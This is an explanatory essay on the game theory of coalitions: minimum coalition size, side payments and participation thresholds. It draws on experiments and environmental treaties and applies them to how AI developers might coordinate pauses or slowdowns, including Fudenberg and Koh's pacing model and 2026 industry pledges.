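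The developers can illustrate how this might happen, though Snidal's models were different. At a cost of 38, A pauses alone and gets 2, while the other four get 40 each. If A's share of the harm then falls to 30%, while B's rises to 30% and C's to 20%, A would lose 8 by pausing alone, so B can no longer count on it to do so. If A and B pause together, they get 22 each and the other three get 60 each, which raises the group's total from 162 to 224. A is better off than before its decline, and only B, which used to ride free, is worse off. Other pairs might form instead, or none, so a better result is possible but not guaranteed.

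Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation could survive a leader's decline, but called his defence of that conclusion ill-founded. They supported it with a different model, in which small states can gain from the decline. Hovi and Rasch were surprised to find that the leader can gain too.

By 1989, critics had challenged the theory's assumptions about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that they overstated their case, because these assumptions let the theory represent real barriers to free trade. One barrier is that states' best choices depend on what other states do, and another is that some states know things that others don't. Both seem harder for a small group to overcome than for a single state acting alone.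 Gowa thought the theory's worst flaw was its neglect of the politics of trade among states with no authority above them.

Those politics also limit what a list of viable sets can predict. In a note, Gowa observed that an agreement can in theory make every state better off without disturbing the balance of power between them. But the states would need to know one another's preferences and agree on how to measure their gains, which she thought unlikely. A state that worries about its rivals' gains might refuse to join a viable set, especially if the outsiders gained most.

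*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) as the successor to a single dominant power. On this account, economic power is still concentrated, but in several countries that manage crises together. This is the k-group in practice, though a smaller group of countries might have been able to do the same.

By 2008 Stone and colleagues considered hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited", with little empirical evidence behind it. They still thought the relative sizes of states mattered, and built a model in which the largest state chooses whom to ask for contributions and how much to demand. Asking for more keeps some countries out. A very large leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily. As the leader declines, participation generally rises and members contribute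 less. More members therefore don't necessarily mean more restraint, and you can compare the sizes of two coalitions only if both demand the same thing of their members.

### Paying the members who would lose

A set can fail because one member loses, even though the members' total gain is positive. In the earlier version, where pausing costs a developer 1.6 times its own share of the harm, A and C remove 55% of the harm if they both pause. A pays 64 and ends up 9 worse off, while C pays 24 and ends up 31 better off. If C paid A between 9 and 31, both would gain. This is a *side payment*, a transfer that makes up for an unequal division of costs and benefits.

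With side payments, the additive example has a single k again. If m developers pause and their combined share of the harm is s, each benefits by s, so the total benefit is ms. Their total cost is 1.6s. The total gain is therefore

(m − 1.6)s,

which is positive for any two developers, whatever their sizes. If the cost were 2.5 times each developer's share, any three would be enough. In general, k is the smallest whole number greater than the multiple.

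Payments between members make no difference when everyone's cost is 46. The members of a set then all gain or all lose the same amount, so either nobody needs compensation or nobody can afford to give it. Payments do help in the ranked group of ten. When nine hold back, the ninth member loses 1, but the first gains 14 and can cover that loss.

Some actors can pay another to hold back instead of doing so themselves. If A alone paused, it would give up 64 and gain 40, a net loss of 24, while each of the other four would gain 40. They could cover A's loss by paying a little over 6 each, which is less than any of them would lose by pausing. A list of viable sets that ignores payments would omit this arrangement, because A alone isn't a viable set.

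A wide range of side payments may be large enough for the recipient and small enough for the payer. Here, A and C have 22 to divide between them. A has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If it could persuade C that pausing cost it 80 instead of 64, C would think that A needed at least 25, when 9 would do. C has a reason to understate how much the harm worries it. Each may also delay, to show that it can manage without a deal.

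C may also hope that someone else will pay. If D paid A and the two of them paused, C would get 50 without pausing or paying, while the most it could keep from its own deal with A is 22. D and E can reason the same way, so each may wait for another to pay, and the free-rider problem that the payment was supposed to solve returns.

Bargaining is hardest when nobody can be replaced. Suppose the full harm occurs if even one developer races, and each developer again loses 46 by pausing. If all five pause, each has a net gain of 54. Each could refuse to pause unless the other four handed over almost all of their combined gain of 216, but at most one of the five could get this.

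A developer that expects payment for pausing may also want to become a larger source of harm first, because bigger developers have more to give up and can ask for more. If the buyers can't tell which activity would have happened anyway, they may pay a developer to stop work it started in order to be paid for stopping.

Transfers can penalise as well as compensate. In one of FAO's examples, a player who free-rides on the other's effort must pay them a fine of 3. The stronger party accepts the rule for itself to bind the weaker one. For example, all the landowners in a village may have to work equally on a canal that mostly benefits the largest landowner. The weaker party may then be trapped, as the companies that bought safety certificates were.

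## Writing a minimum number of members into an agreement

A fine applies only to those who have accepted it, so somebody still has to sign first. A developer that pauses before it knows who else will pause may end up alone, with a loss of 0.084. A *participation threshold* removes this risk because the agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of actors has joined.

### A pledge that waits for others

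In this example, the same five equal developers each have a 10% risk and give up 0.15 by pausing. Each decides whether to sign a pledge to pause, and the pledge takes effect only if the number of signatures reaches the threshold. The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by signing instead of staying out.

| Others who sign | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 5 |
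|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.069 | +0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.060 | −0.060 | +0.160 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | +0.260 |

With the threshold set at k, which is three here, nobody who signs can end up worse off than if everyone had raced. But a developer gains by signing only if exactly two others sign. If it expects three others to sign, it would rather stay out and let them pause.

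With a threshold of five, signing is never worse than staying out, and it is better if the other four have signed. Racing was each developer's dominant choice when choosing directly between pausing and racing. The clause changes this because a developer that stays out now gets 0 instead of the free rider's 0.310.

A threshold of two, which is below k, gives no developer a reason to sign. The second developer to sign loses 0.011, and any that signs later gives up the chance to free-ride. Developers that had underestimated how much they would lose by pausing might still sign, and the agreement would then bind them and leave them worse off.

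To make a pledge of this kind, a company that says it would pause "if others did" would also have to say how many others it means and what they would have to stop doing.

### Choosing the number

Suppose four of the developers are willing to pause and the fifth will race whatever happens. With a threshold of three, each of the four would like the other three to sign without it. With a threshold of four, each of them gets 0.160 if it signs and nothing if it doesn't, because the pledge depends on every signature. With a threshold of five, the pledge never takes effect. The best threshold is therefore the number of willing developers, but organisers may not know that number, because a developer that hopes to free-ride has a reason to seem unwilling.

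If all five are willing to sign, a threshold of five gives each of them 0.260. A threshold of four gives four of them 0.160 and the fifth 0.310, an average of 0.190, whether or not the fifth is willing. So a threshold of five gives the higher expected average only if the chance that all five will sign is at least 73%.

If the attempt at five fails, the organisers can try again with four. But if the fifth developer expects them to do that, the pause no longer depends on its signature, and it will stay out to get 0.310. A threshold of five works only if the other four would abandon the pause after one refusal, even though they could still gain 0.160 each by continuing. A threshold of three doesn't require this commitment, because two developers would lose by going ahead without the third.

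Organisers may not know k either. When the estimate of what a member gives up by pausing could be wrong by half in either direction, k was between two and four. A threshold of four protects the signatories across that range. If fewer would have been enough, the agreement may not take effect even when three members could have gained, but nobody pauses at a loss.

### A headcount or a share

When the actors are unequal, a minimum number of members can bring an agreement into force for a coalition that loses by it. In the earlier example, developers A to E caused 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the harm, and each gave up 46 by pausing. C, D and E would meet a threshold of three members, but together they cause only 35% of the harm, so each would end up 11 worse off. If the threshold were instead just over 46% of the harm, they could keep racing until A or B joined.

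A threshold based on shares of the harm can also give one actor a veto. A can block any agreement that needs members responsible for more than 60% of the harm, because the other four account for only 60% together. If the threshold is above 75%, B has a veto too. A large developer could use its veto to demand payment or weaker terms. If the agreement instead required any four of the five developers to join, no single developer could block it.

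Contributions of different sizes can also make it hard to find a group in which everyone is needed. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, studied people who each decide whether to give all they have to a project that succeeds only if the gifts reach a set total. If it succeeds, everyone receives a fraction of the amount given. In one of their examples, the project needs 12, ten people have 2 each, five people have 5 each, and everyone's fraction is 35%. Six of the smaller givers can make it succeed, and so can three of the larger ones, but no mixture of the two is stable. Giving is worthwhile for a person with 5 only if the total reaches at least 14.3, and then a person with 2 can stop giving and the project will still succeed.

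Chen and colleagues proved that deciding whether any successful group exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of people grows. Five companies can check every possible group, but a large group with very unequal members may have no practical way to find an arrangement that works, even if one exists.

Each actor can name its own condition for pausing instead of agreeing on one threshold. Suppose each of the five unequal developers loses 1.2 times its share of the harm by pausing. D and E then gain if the coalition covers more than 12% of the harm, C if it covers more than 18%, B more than 30% and A more than 48%. If each signs on those terms, D and E satisfy each other's conditions, and all five can end up pausing.

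But A would do better by not signing, since it gains 60 if the other four pause without it and 52 if all five pause. The others can make A's signature decisive only by demanding more than they need, for example by making their own pledges conditional on A's. They then risk getting nothing if A refuses.

### Joining in steps and leaving

An agreement can have more than one threshold. For example, three of five developers might begin a pause under a rule that the other two can join only together, since neither would join alone.

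The developers could also start with the milder safeguard, which requires a developer to give up 0.05, halves its risk, and has a k of 2. If all five adopt it, a developer that then pauses gives up a further 0.10 and removes its remaining 5% risk. Two developers would lose by pausing together, while three would gain 0.029 each, so the agreement to pause needs a threshold of at least three, whatever the threshold was for the safeguard.

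Under Article 55 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because members leave and its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement remained binding on the other members.

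Under that default rule, each of five pausing developers would gain by leaving, because the other four would still have to pause. Requiring five signatures for the pledge to take effect would have made each one decisive when the developers joined, but not afterwards. To keep each member decisive, the pledge must also lapse when membership falls below five, so that a member that leaves gets 0 instead of 0.310. The remaining four could sign a new agreement the next day, though, so the threat to let the pause lapse is easiest to believe when the agreement has exactly k members.

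### What people do in experiments

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) tested whether people contribute when they know that their contribution is decisive. Members of small groups could each contribute a fixed sum of money, and the group received a reward only if enough of them did. Groups that could talk beforehand named exactly as many contributors as they needed, and always succeeded. Among groups that couldn't talk, 35% fell short, and slightly more than half of the successful ones wasted money because too many people contributed.

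Van de Kragt and colleagues thought that naming the contributors worked because each one knew the reward depended on their contribution and could expect the others to reason the same way. They noted that contributing was still not a dominant strategy, since a named member who expected another to drop out would do better to keep the money. In their experiment, the threshold was part of the payoffs. In a multi-person prisoner's dilemma, four people's restraint is still worth something when a fifth drops out, so an agreement has to create the threshold, and the members have to believe it is real.

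Other experiments let people create a binding agreement. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, showed in theory that players might set up an institution to enforce contributions from only some of the group. Their subjects did form institutions, which raised cooperation, but they did so more often when everyone, or nearly everyone, was willing to join. The successful coalitions therefore tended to be larger than the theory of stable size predicts, since it implies small coalitions with free riders outside them.

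In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the game with groups of four, eight and twelve. Each player starts with 10 and can keep it or put it into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 2.4 and divide equally. Before contributing, players say whether they are willing to commit. Those who are willing learn how many they are and then vote. If all vote yes, each must contribute the full 10 and pay a fee of 1. A single no vote cancels the commitment for everyone.

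In groups of four, eight and twelve, the smallest coalition that gains, k, is half the group. Everyone gets 10 if nobody contributes and 23 if the whole group commits. If exactly k players commit, each of them gets 11 and each outsider gets 22. Detemple and Kosfeld could therefore change the size of the group without changing what each member of a coalition of half the group would earn.

Groups of four formed institutions, but groups of eight and twelve almost never did. When everyone was willing to commit, the vote succeeded about as often in large groups as in small ones, but large groups almost always included someone who wasn't willing. When at least three-quarters were willing, most of them would have gone ahead without the rest, but a few objected. The share of objectors didn't fall as groups grew, so a larger coalition was more likely to contain one. If, hypothetically, each willing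 player had a 90% chance of voting yes, three would all agree 73% of the time and nine only 39%.

The objectors may have disliked being worse off than the free riders. Detemple and Kosfeld used a standard model in which a person subtracts from their own payoff some multiple of the average amount by which others are ahead. In a coalition of two out of four, a member gains 1 by going ahead but falls 11 behind each of the two outsiders, so anybody whose multiple is above 0.14 will vote no. In a coalition of three, a member gains 7 and falls behind only one outsider, so only somebody whose multiple is above 1.9 will vote no. This is a reason to set a threshold above k even when k has been calculated correctly.

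The experiment is stronger evidence against giving every signatory a second vote than against participation thresholds. If the threshold had been nine out of twelve from the start, a player who objected to free riders could have refused to sign without stopping nine others. But requiring all twelve would probably have failed, because all twelve were rarely willing. Detemple and Kosfeld cited research on shared natural resources in which medium-sized groups organised most successfully. In one study, these groups had around 60 to 80 households. Such groups may have advantages that strangers in a laboratory lack, or the successful ones may have grown to that size because they were already working well.

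How many people join also depends on what the agreement demands and who decides it. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, much as the theory predicts. When all the players had to negotiate a common minimum contribution, they often came close to the best outcome for the group. Under such a rule, the lowest proposal becomes everyone's minimum, so nobody has to give more than they offered, and the person with the lowest offer knows that raising it will raise everyone else's contribution too.

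Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, reported a clearer conflict with the theory. Coalitions in their experiment were larger when the public good was worth more to each player, but the straight-line case predicts smaller ones.

### Group size and uncertainty

Without an agreement, larger groups usually find it harder to cooperate in a repeated dilemma. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play a series of games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game lasted about a minute on average, and players could change their choices at any moment. In the basic version, everyone earned at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone cooperator got 6 and a lone defector 18. These payoffs were the same for every group size so that, in theory, cooperation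 would be no harder to sustain in larger groups.

When players could choose only between cooperating and defecting, those in pairs cooperated 57% of the time on average, and those in groups of nine cooperated 13% of the time. In groups of four or more, the players rarely or never all cooperated at once. Groups of three learned to cooperate during the experiment, but larger groups didn't. The cooperation rate in groups of three was 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven.

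k would not have predicted this. In the basic version, cooperators do better than under universal defection once more than half of the other players cooperate, so k is three in groups of both three and four. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attributed the difference to uncertainty about what the others would do. A player who cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, will see cooperation last only if everyone else starts by cooperating. If each of the others is 90% likely to do so, the player has a 90% chance of lasting cooperation in a pair and a 43% chance in a group of nine.

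Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, separated the effect of group size from this uncertainty. They repeatedly drew groups at random from a fixed population that included robots, which cooperated until they met a defection and defected from then on. When a person played only with robots, cooperation was higher in larger groups, because a defection spread faster and the person who started it suffered sooner. When people replaced some of the robots, cooperation fell significantly.

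This is encouraging for participation thresholds, because a pledge that waits for enough signatures removes the risk of being the only one to start. But limiting each signatory to joining fully or not at all may matter a good deal. In other sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let people choose any level of cooperation from none to full, and cooperation fell sharply. They concluded that the intermediate choices led people to escalate conflict instead of gradually building cooperation. Their players had no binding agreement, so the experiment didn't test the two-step pause, but the result is a reason to make each step an all-or-nothing commitment.

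People may also be unsure how much restraint is needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked groups to contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. Groups that knew how much was needed almost always succeeded, and they still did well when the size of the loss was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when the amount needed was uncertain.

If a group needs exactly 150 units, the person who supplies the last one prevents the whole loss. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, that unit has only about a 1% chance of making the difference, and the person is again tempted to keep it. An agreement that takes effect with four signatures gives negotiators a definite threshold even when nobody knows how much restraint would prevent the harm. The fourth signature then brings the agreement into force, although nobody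 can be sure how much good it will do.

### Thresholds in environmental treaties

Environmental treaties often combine a headcount with a share of the harmful activity:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Share needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 | January 1989 |
| **Kyoto Protocol (1997)** | 55 | Industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | February 2005 |
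| **Paris Agreement (2015)** | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | November 2016 |

None of these figures measures k, which would require estimates of what each country would lose and gain. Negotiators choose a threshold partly so that the treaty will enter into force, preferably soon, and so that no single country can stop it.

For the Montreal Protocol, k may have been far below the legal threshold. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain much more than it spent even if it alone cut its use of ozone-depleting substances. If that estimate was right, k was 1 in Hardin's sense, yet the treaty required eleven members. The threshold could still be useful, because countries that would gain by acting alone gain more if others act too, and face less risk of production moving abroad.

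The Kyoto Protocol shows how a holdout can acquire a veto. The United States produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and Russia about 17%. The treaty needed ratification by countries producing at least 55% of those emissions. The United States couldn't block it alone, although it could have if the threshold had been 65%. After the United States declined to ratify in 2001, however, the remaining countries couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

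Russia's ratification also shows why a share of past activity can be a poor measure of restraint. The treaty limited Russia's emissions to their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia therefore added 17 percentage points towards the threshold without having to cut anything. If k depends on how much harm the members remove, a country in that position should count for very little.

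The Paris Agreement reached its threshold in less than a year. Each country decides how much to promise, so it gives up little by joining even if few others do. For the same reason, reaching the 55% threshold doesn't show whether the members gain by restraint. The agreement sets no common level of restraint from which to calculate k, and a country can count towards the threshold while promising no more than it would have done anyway.

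### Signatures nobody can check

A participation threshold removes the advantage of refusing to sign, but a signatory can still break its promise. Suppose three developers sign an agreement with a threshold of three and one secretly keeps racing. The agreement takes effect, the two that pause lose 0.011 each, and the one that cheats gains 0.139. With a threshold of five, a single secret racer gets 0.310, the same as it would get by openly free riding while four others pause.

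Raising the threshold to four would ensure that three developers pause even if one cheats. But if all four are honest, any three of them are enough to reach k, so each has less reason to fear that cheating would make the pause unprofitable for the others.

The agreement could instead count a developer only after inspectors confirm that it has paused. At least one developer would then have to pause before the agreement took effect, and would again risk pausing alone. Developers can avoid this risk by letting inspectors in when they sign and pausing only once the threshold is reached, provided that the inspectors can tell whether work has stopped.

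## Estimating the number for AI developers

Inspectors can't confirm that a developer has paused unless everyone agrees on what a pause is, and in 2026 people used the word for very different kinds of restraint, each with its own k. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would give safety work time to catch up, but said this would not mean halting training. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks. Other people wanted an open-ended stop.

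We found no measured value of k for AI developers. Estimating it requires knowing which developers could take the lead while the others hold back, what a developer loses by falling behind, how much its restraint lowers the risk, and how its rivals respond. Nobody knows these things well, so every number in the next two tables is invented.

### The restraint and the group

The American companies in the debate were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

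If that is right, the size of the group depends on how long the restraint lasts. A developer eight months behind can't take the lead during a six-week delay, but it easily could during an open-ended pause. The group might have two members for a delay of a few weeks and more than five for an open-ended pause.

The table below uses the five equal developers from the earlier examples, each with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. It compares an open-ended pause, a six-week delay spent on safety work, and having outside evaluators work inside the company to check its safety practices.

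| Restraint | A member's own risk falls to | A member gives up | k | k if it gives up half as much | k if it gives up twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended pause** | 0 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Six-week delay** | 9% | 0.015 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Outside evaluators** | 9.5% | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A k of 1 here is Hardin's kind, where a developer gains by acting alone. The evaluators have a k of 1 because they require so little of the developer, although they also achieve little. The six-week delay has the same k as the pause because it requires a tenth of the sacrifice and removes a tenth of the member's risk.

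However, the delay is much more sensitive to leakage than the open-ended pause. Suppose that when one developer delays, each of the other four hurries a little, and its risk rises from 10% to 10.5%. The delay lowers the developer's own risk by one percentage point, but the four rivals together add two, so the total risk rises. With that much leakage, k rises from 3 to 4 for the delay but stays at 3 for the open-ended pause.

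### Which input matters most

The next table returns to the open-ended pause, which has a k of 3, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | k |
|---|---|
| Each developer's risk is 20% | 2 |
| Each developer's risk is 5% | 4 |
| Each developer's risk is 2% | No coalition gains |
| There are three developers | 2 |
| There are eight developers | 3 |
| Rivals' risk rises to 12% when anyone pauses | 3 |
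| Rivals' risk rises to 15% when anyone pauses | 4 |

Halving the risk has the same effect on k as doubling the cost. A company can make a reasonable guess at the cost from its revenue and its rivals' release dates, but it has no comparable basis for estimating the risk. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". These estimates are for the whole industry, not one company's contribution to the risk. It is easy to find estimates of the risk that differ fivefold, and in the table a difference that large changes the result from a k of 3 to no k.

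The same catastrophe can also matter differently to a company and to the people who run it. Managers and staff could lose their lives, while a company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future profits, so avoiding a small risk may not justify any delay for the company.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company continuously chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of what it has developed so far. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither company can affect.

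There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the gap widens. It continues even during a pause, because the firm's existing models are still ahead of what anyone can make safe.

Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if both advance. Development costs nothing. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to everyone else.

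Only the leader's capability affects the risk, so a firm that is behind can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *pacing* strategy, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader advances at speed g while the follower closes the gap. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they both advance at speed g. If the firms are level with each other but slightly above the threshold, they wait for it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still expose them to disaster.

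The leader's pause thus costs it the lead. In return, it gets a rival that will also slow down.

To see whether this is worthwhile, suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race from the threshold, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but nothing threatens them. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate and λ to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh found three cases:

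- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing in any equilibrium where they respond only to the current state of the race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

If the risk grows with distance, λ stands for the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount.

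In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the firms' discount rate is 3, and λ is equivalent to 0.9. The two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so this is a middle case. Two firms that start level on the threshold would each get 0.400 times their initial rate of profit by pacing, compared with 0.345 by racing.

Racing remains an equilibrium because neither firm can get the 0.400 by slowing down alone. Suppose one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it avoids the danger briefly, but the danger returns when the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh calculated that the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it does better to race, though only by 1.5%. The follower also has a reason to race, since slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it.

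Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms each make pacing possible in more cases. But faster safety research doesn't guarantee pacing, because when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### Reading k from the model

Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate k, but you can calculate it from their payoffs by simplifying the game. In the simplified version, all firms start at the threshold, each chooses once and for all, and the risk above the threshold is constant. The other values come from their example.

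| Risk above the threshold | Both pace | You race, your rival paces | Both race | You pace, your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 |

At a risk of 0.3, there is no k, because both firms do better by racing. At 0.9, k is 2 and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.2, k is still 2, but a firm no longer wants to race if its rival is pacing.

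In the middle row, a firm gets 0.417 by racing only if its rival never reacts. In the full model, the rival can start racing too, and this threat makes pacing possible.

The threat works only if the rival notices. Companies often have internal models well ahead of the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also studied the case where a firm's progress stays hidden, and earns nothing, until a fixed delay has passed. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds up a lead that its rival can't close. In the simplified example, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, or at most 0.09 when the risk is 0.6. If a unit were a year, these limits would be about seven months and one month. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, so they may make much more restraint possible even if they remove little risk by themselves.

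In the third case, where risk is above (1 − g)α, there is nearly a k of 1, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows. This applies only to the leader, and only until the rival catches up.

The model has only two firms. Suppose a third starts half a unit of capability behind them and races whatever they do. With g at 0.5, it needs one unit of time to catch the two leaders if they pace. Until then it doesn't affect the risk, and it takes no business from the leaders that it wouldn't also have taken if they had raced. The two leaders therefore gain by pacing under the same conditions as before, and k is 2. Once the third firm catches up, the other two can no longer lower the risk by holding back, and k becomes 3. If all three start level, k is 3 from the beginning.

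The third firm might also stop racing at that point, since it would face the same danger as the others. But each firm would then have two rivals to watch instead of one, and any of the three could restart the race.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares the AI race to a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit otherwise, so an agreement to hunt the stag needs trust but no enforcement.

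The essay considers two sides that can each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or refrain. If neither builds it, both get 0. Suppose that winning with an AI you can control is worth W, that losing to such an AI costs you W, and that losing control of the AI costs both sides H. The chance of losing control is q, whoever wins. A side that builds alone then gets

(1 − q)W − qH,

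which is less than 0 when q is greater than W/(W + H). Above that point, neither side wants to build if the other refrains, and the game is a stag hunt. Below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%.

The essay is a reply to people who think an agreement is impossible. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that a side that stops building can't retaliate if the other wins in secret, so deterrence would need a chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%". In these terms, the crossover is above 50% only if losing control is less bad than winning is good. How bad it is to lose to the other side doesn't affect the crossover, but it does affect how much worse off you are if you refrain and the other side builds.

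k is 2 on either side of the crossover. Both sides get 0 if they refrain and −qH if they race, so they gain by refraining together whenever there is any risk. What the two camps dispute is whether the sides would keep to the agreement. With more than two sides, k equals n, because a single builder creates the full risk.

The estimate depends heavily on W, which one reader of the essay pointed out may be very large. For someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it soon could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying. That person might be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk that would put a more cautious rival in a stag hunt.

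Other opponents of a pause argue that a developer that secretly built a decisive AI might never have to face the others again, so the threat to resume racing wouldn't deter it. They say no inspection could rule this out, because the forbidden research may look like ordinary work until it succeeds. This is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a side that believes in the risk has no wish to cheat, though it may still fear that the other side doesn't believe in it.

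They also argue that somebody who can't estimate the probabilities should minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what they get and the best they could have got. They think regret is greatest for a side that pauses while its rival wins, but the calculation also has to include losing control. If W is 1 and H is 9, a side that pauses has a regret of at most 1, averaged over who would have won, while a side that builds when the other would have refrained can have a regret of 9. The rule favours racing only if the value of winning exceeds the harm from losing control, so the two camps are again disagreeing about W and H.

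Neither argument applies to a developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% if somebody else does. On those figures, if five developers are equally likely to win, the risk of AI going badly is 36% if all five race and 40% if Anthropic drops out. If every developer thinks this way about itself, each expects its own pause to increase the risk and will consider a pause worthwhile only if all five take part.

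Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposed a way to start without any coalition agreeing to slow down. A neutral matchmaker would help pairs of developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up, and spend it on alignment research. Joining would be voluntary, and even the first deal would pay for some safety work. More members would help mainly by making exclusion a stronger threat against developers that dealt with each other directly. But if the research also made AI more capable, each new deal could speed up the race more than it improved safety, and Kapelko concedes that expanding the scheme wouldn't help in that case.

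### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a firm that is behind never pauses. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had also pledged by June to slow down if every rival did the same, which sets the threshold at n.

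In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter that, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. When the blogger thezvi wrote about it a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories asked for the means to slow down together, so the letter isn't evidence that any of them thought their own employer would gain by slowing down alone.

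Amodei's September essay had three steps. Companies would admit evaluators with "employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the full plan.

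On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. One of the signatories, Nvidia, is best known for making the chips the others use, so fewer than six leading developers joined.

Events followed the order you would expect for a measure with a k of 1. One developer adopted evaluators on its own, its main rival followed within days, and others accepted something similar within weeks. But the measure that spread may have been weaker than the one Amodei proposed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that the companies, to protect their intellectual property, were not giving evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implied.

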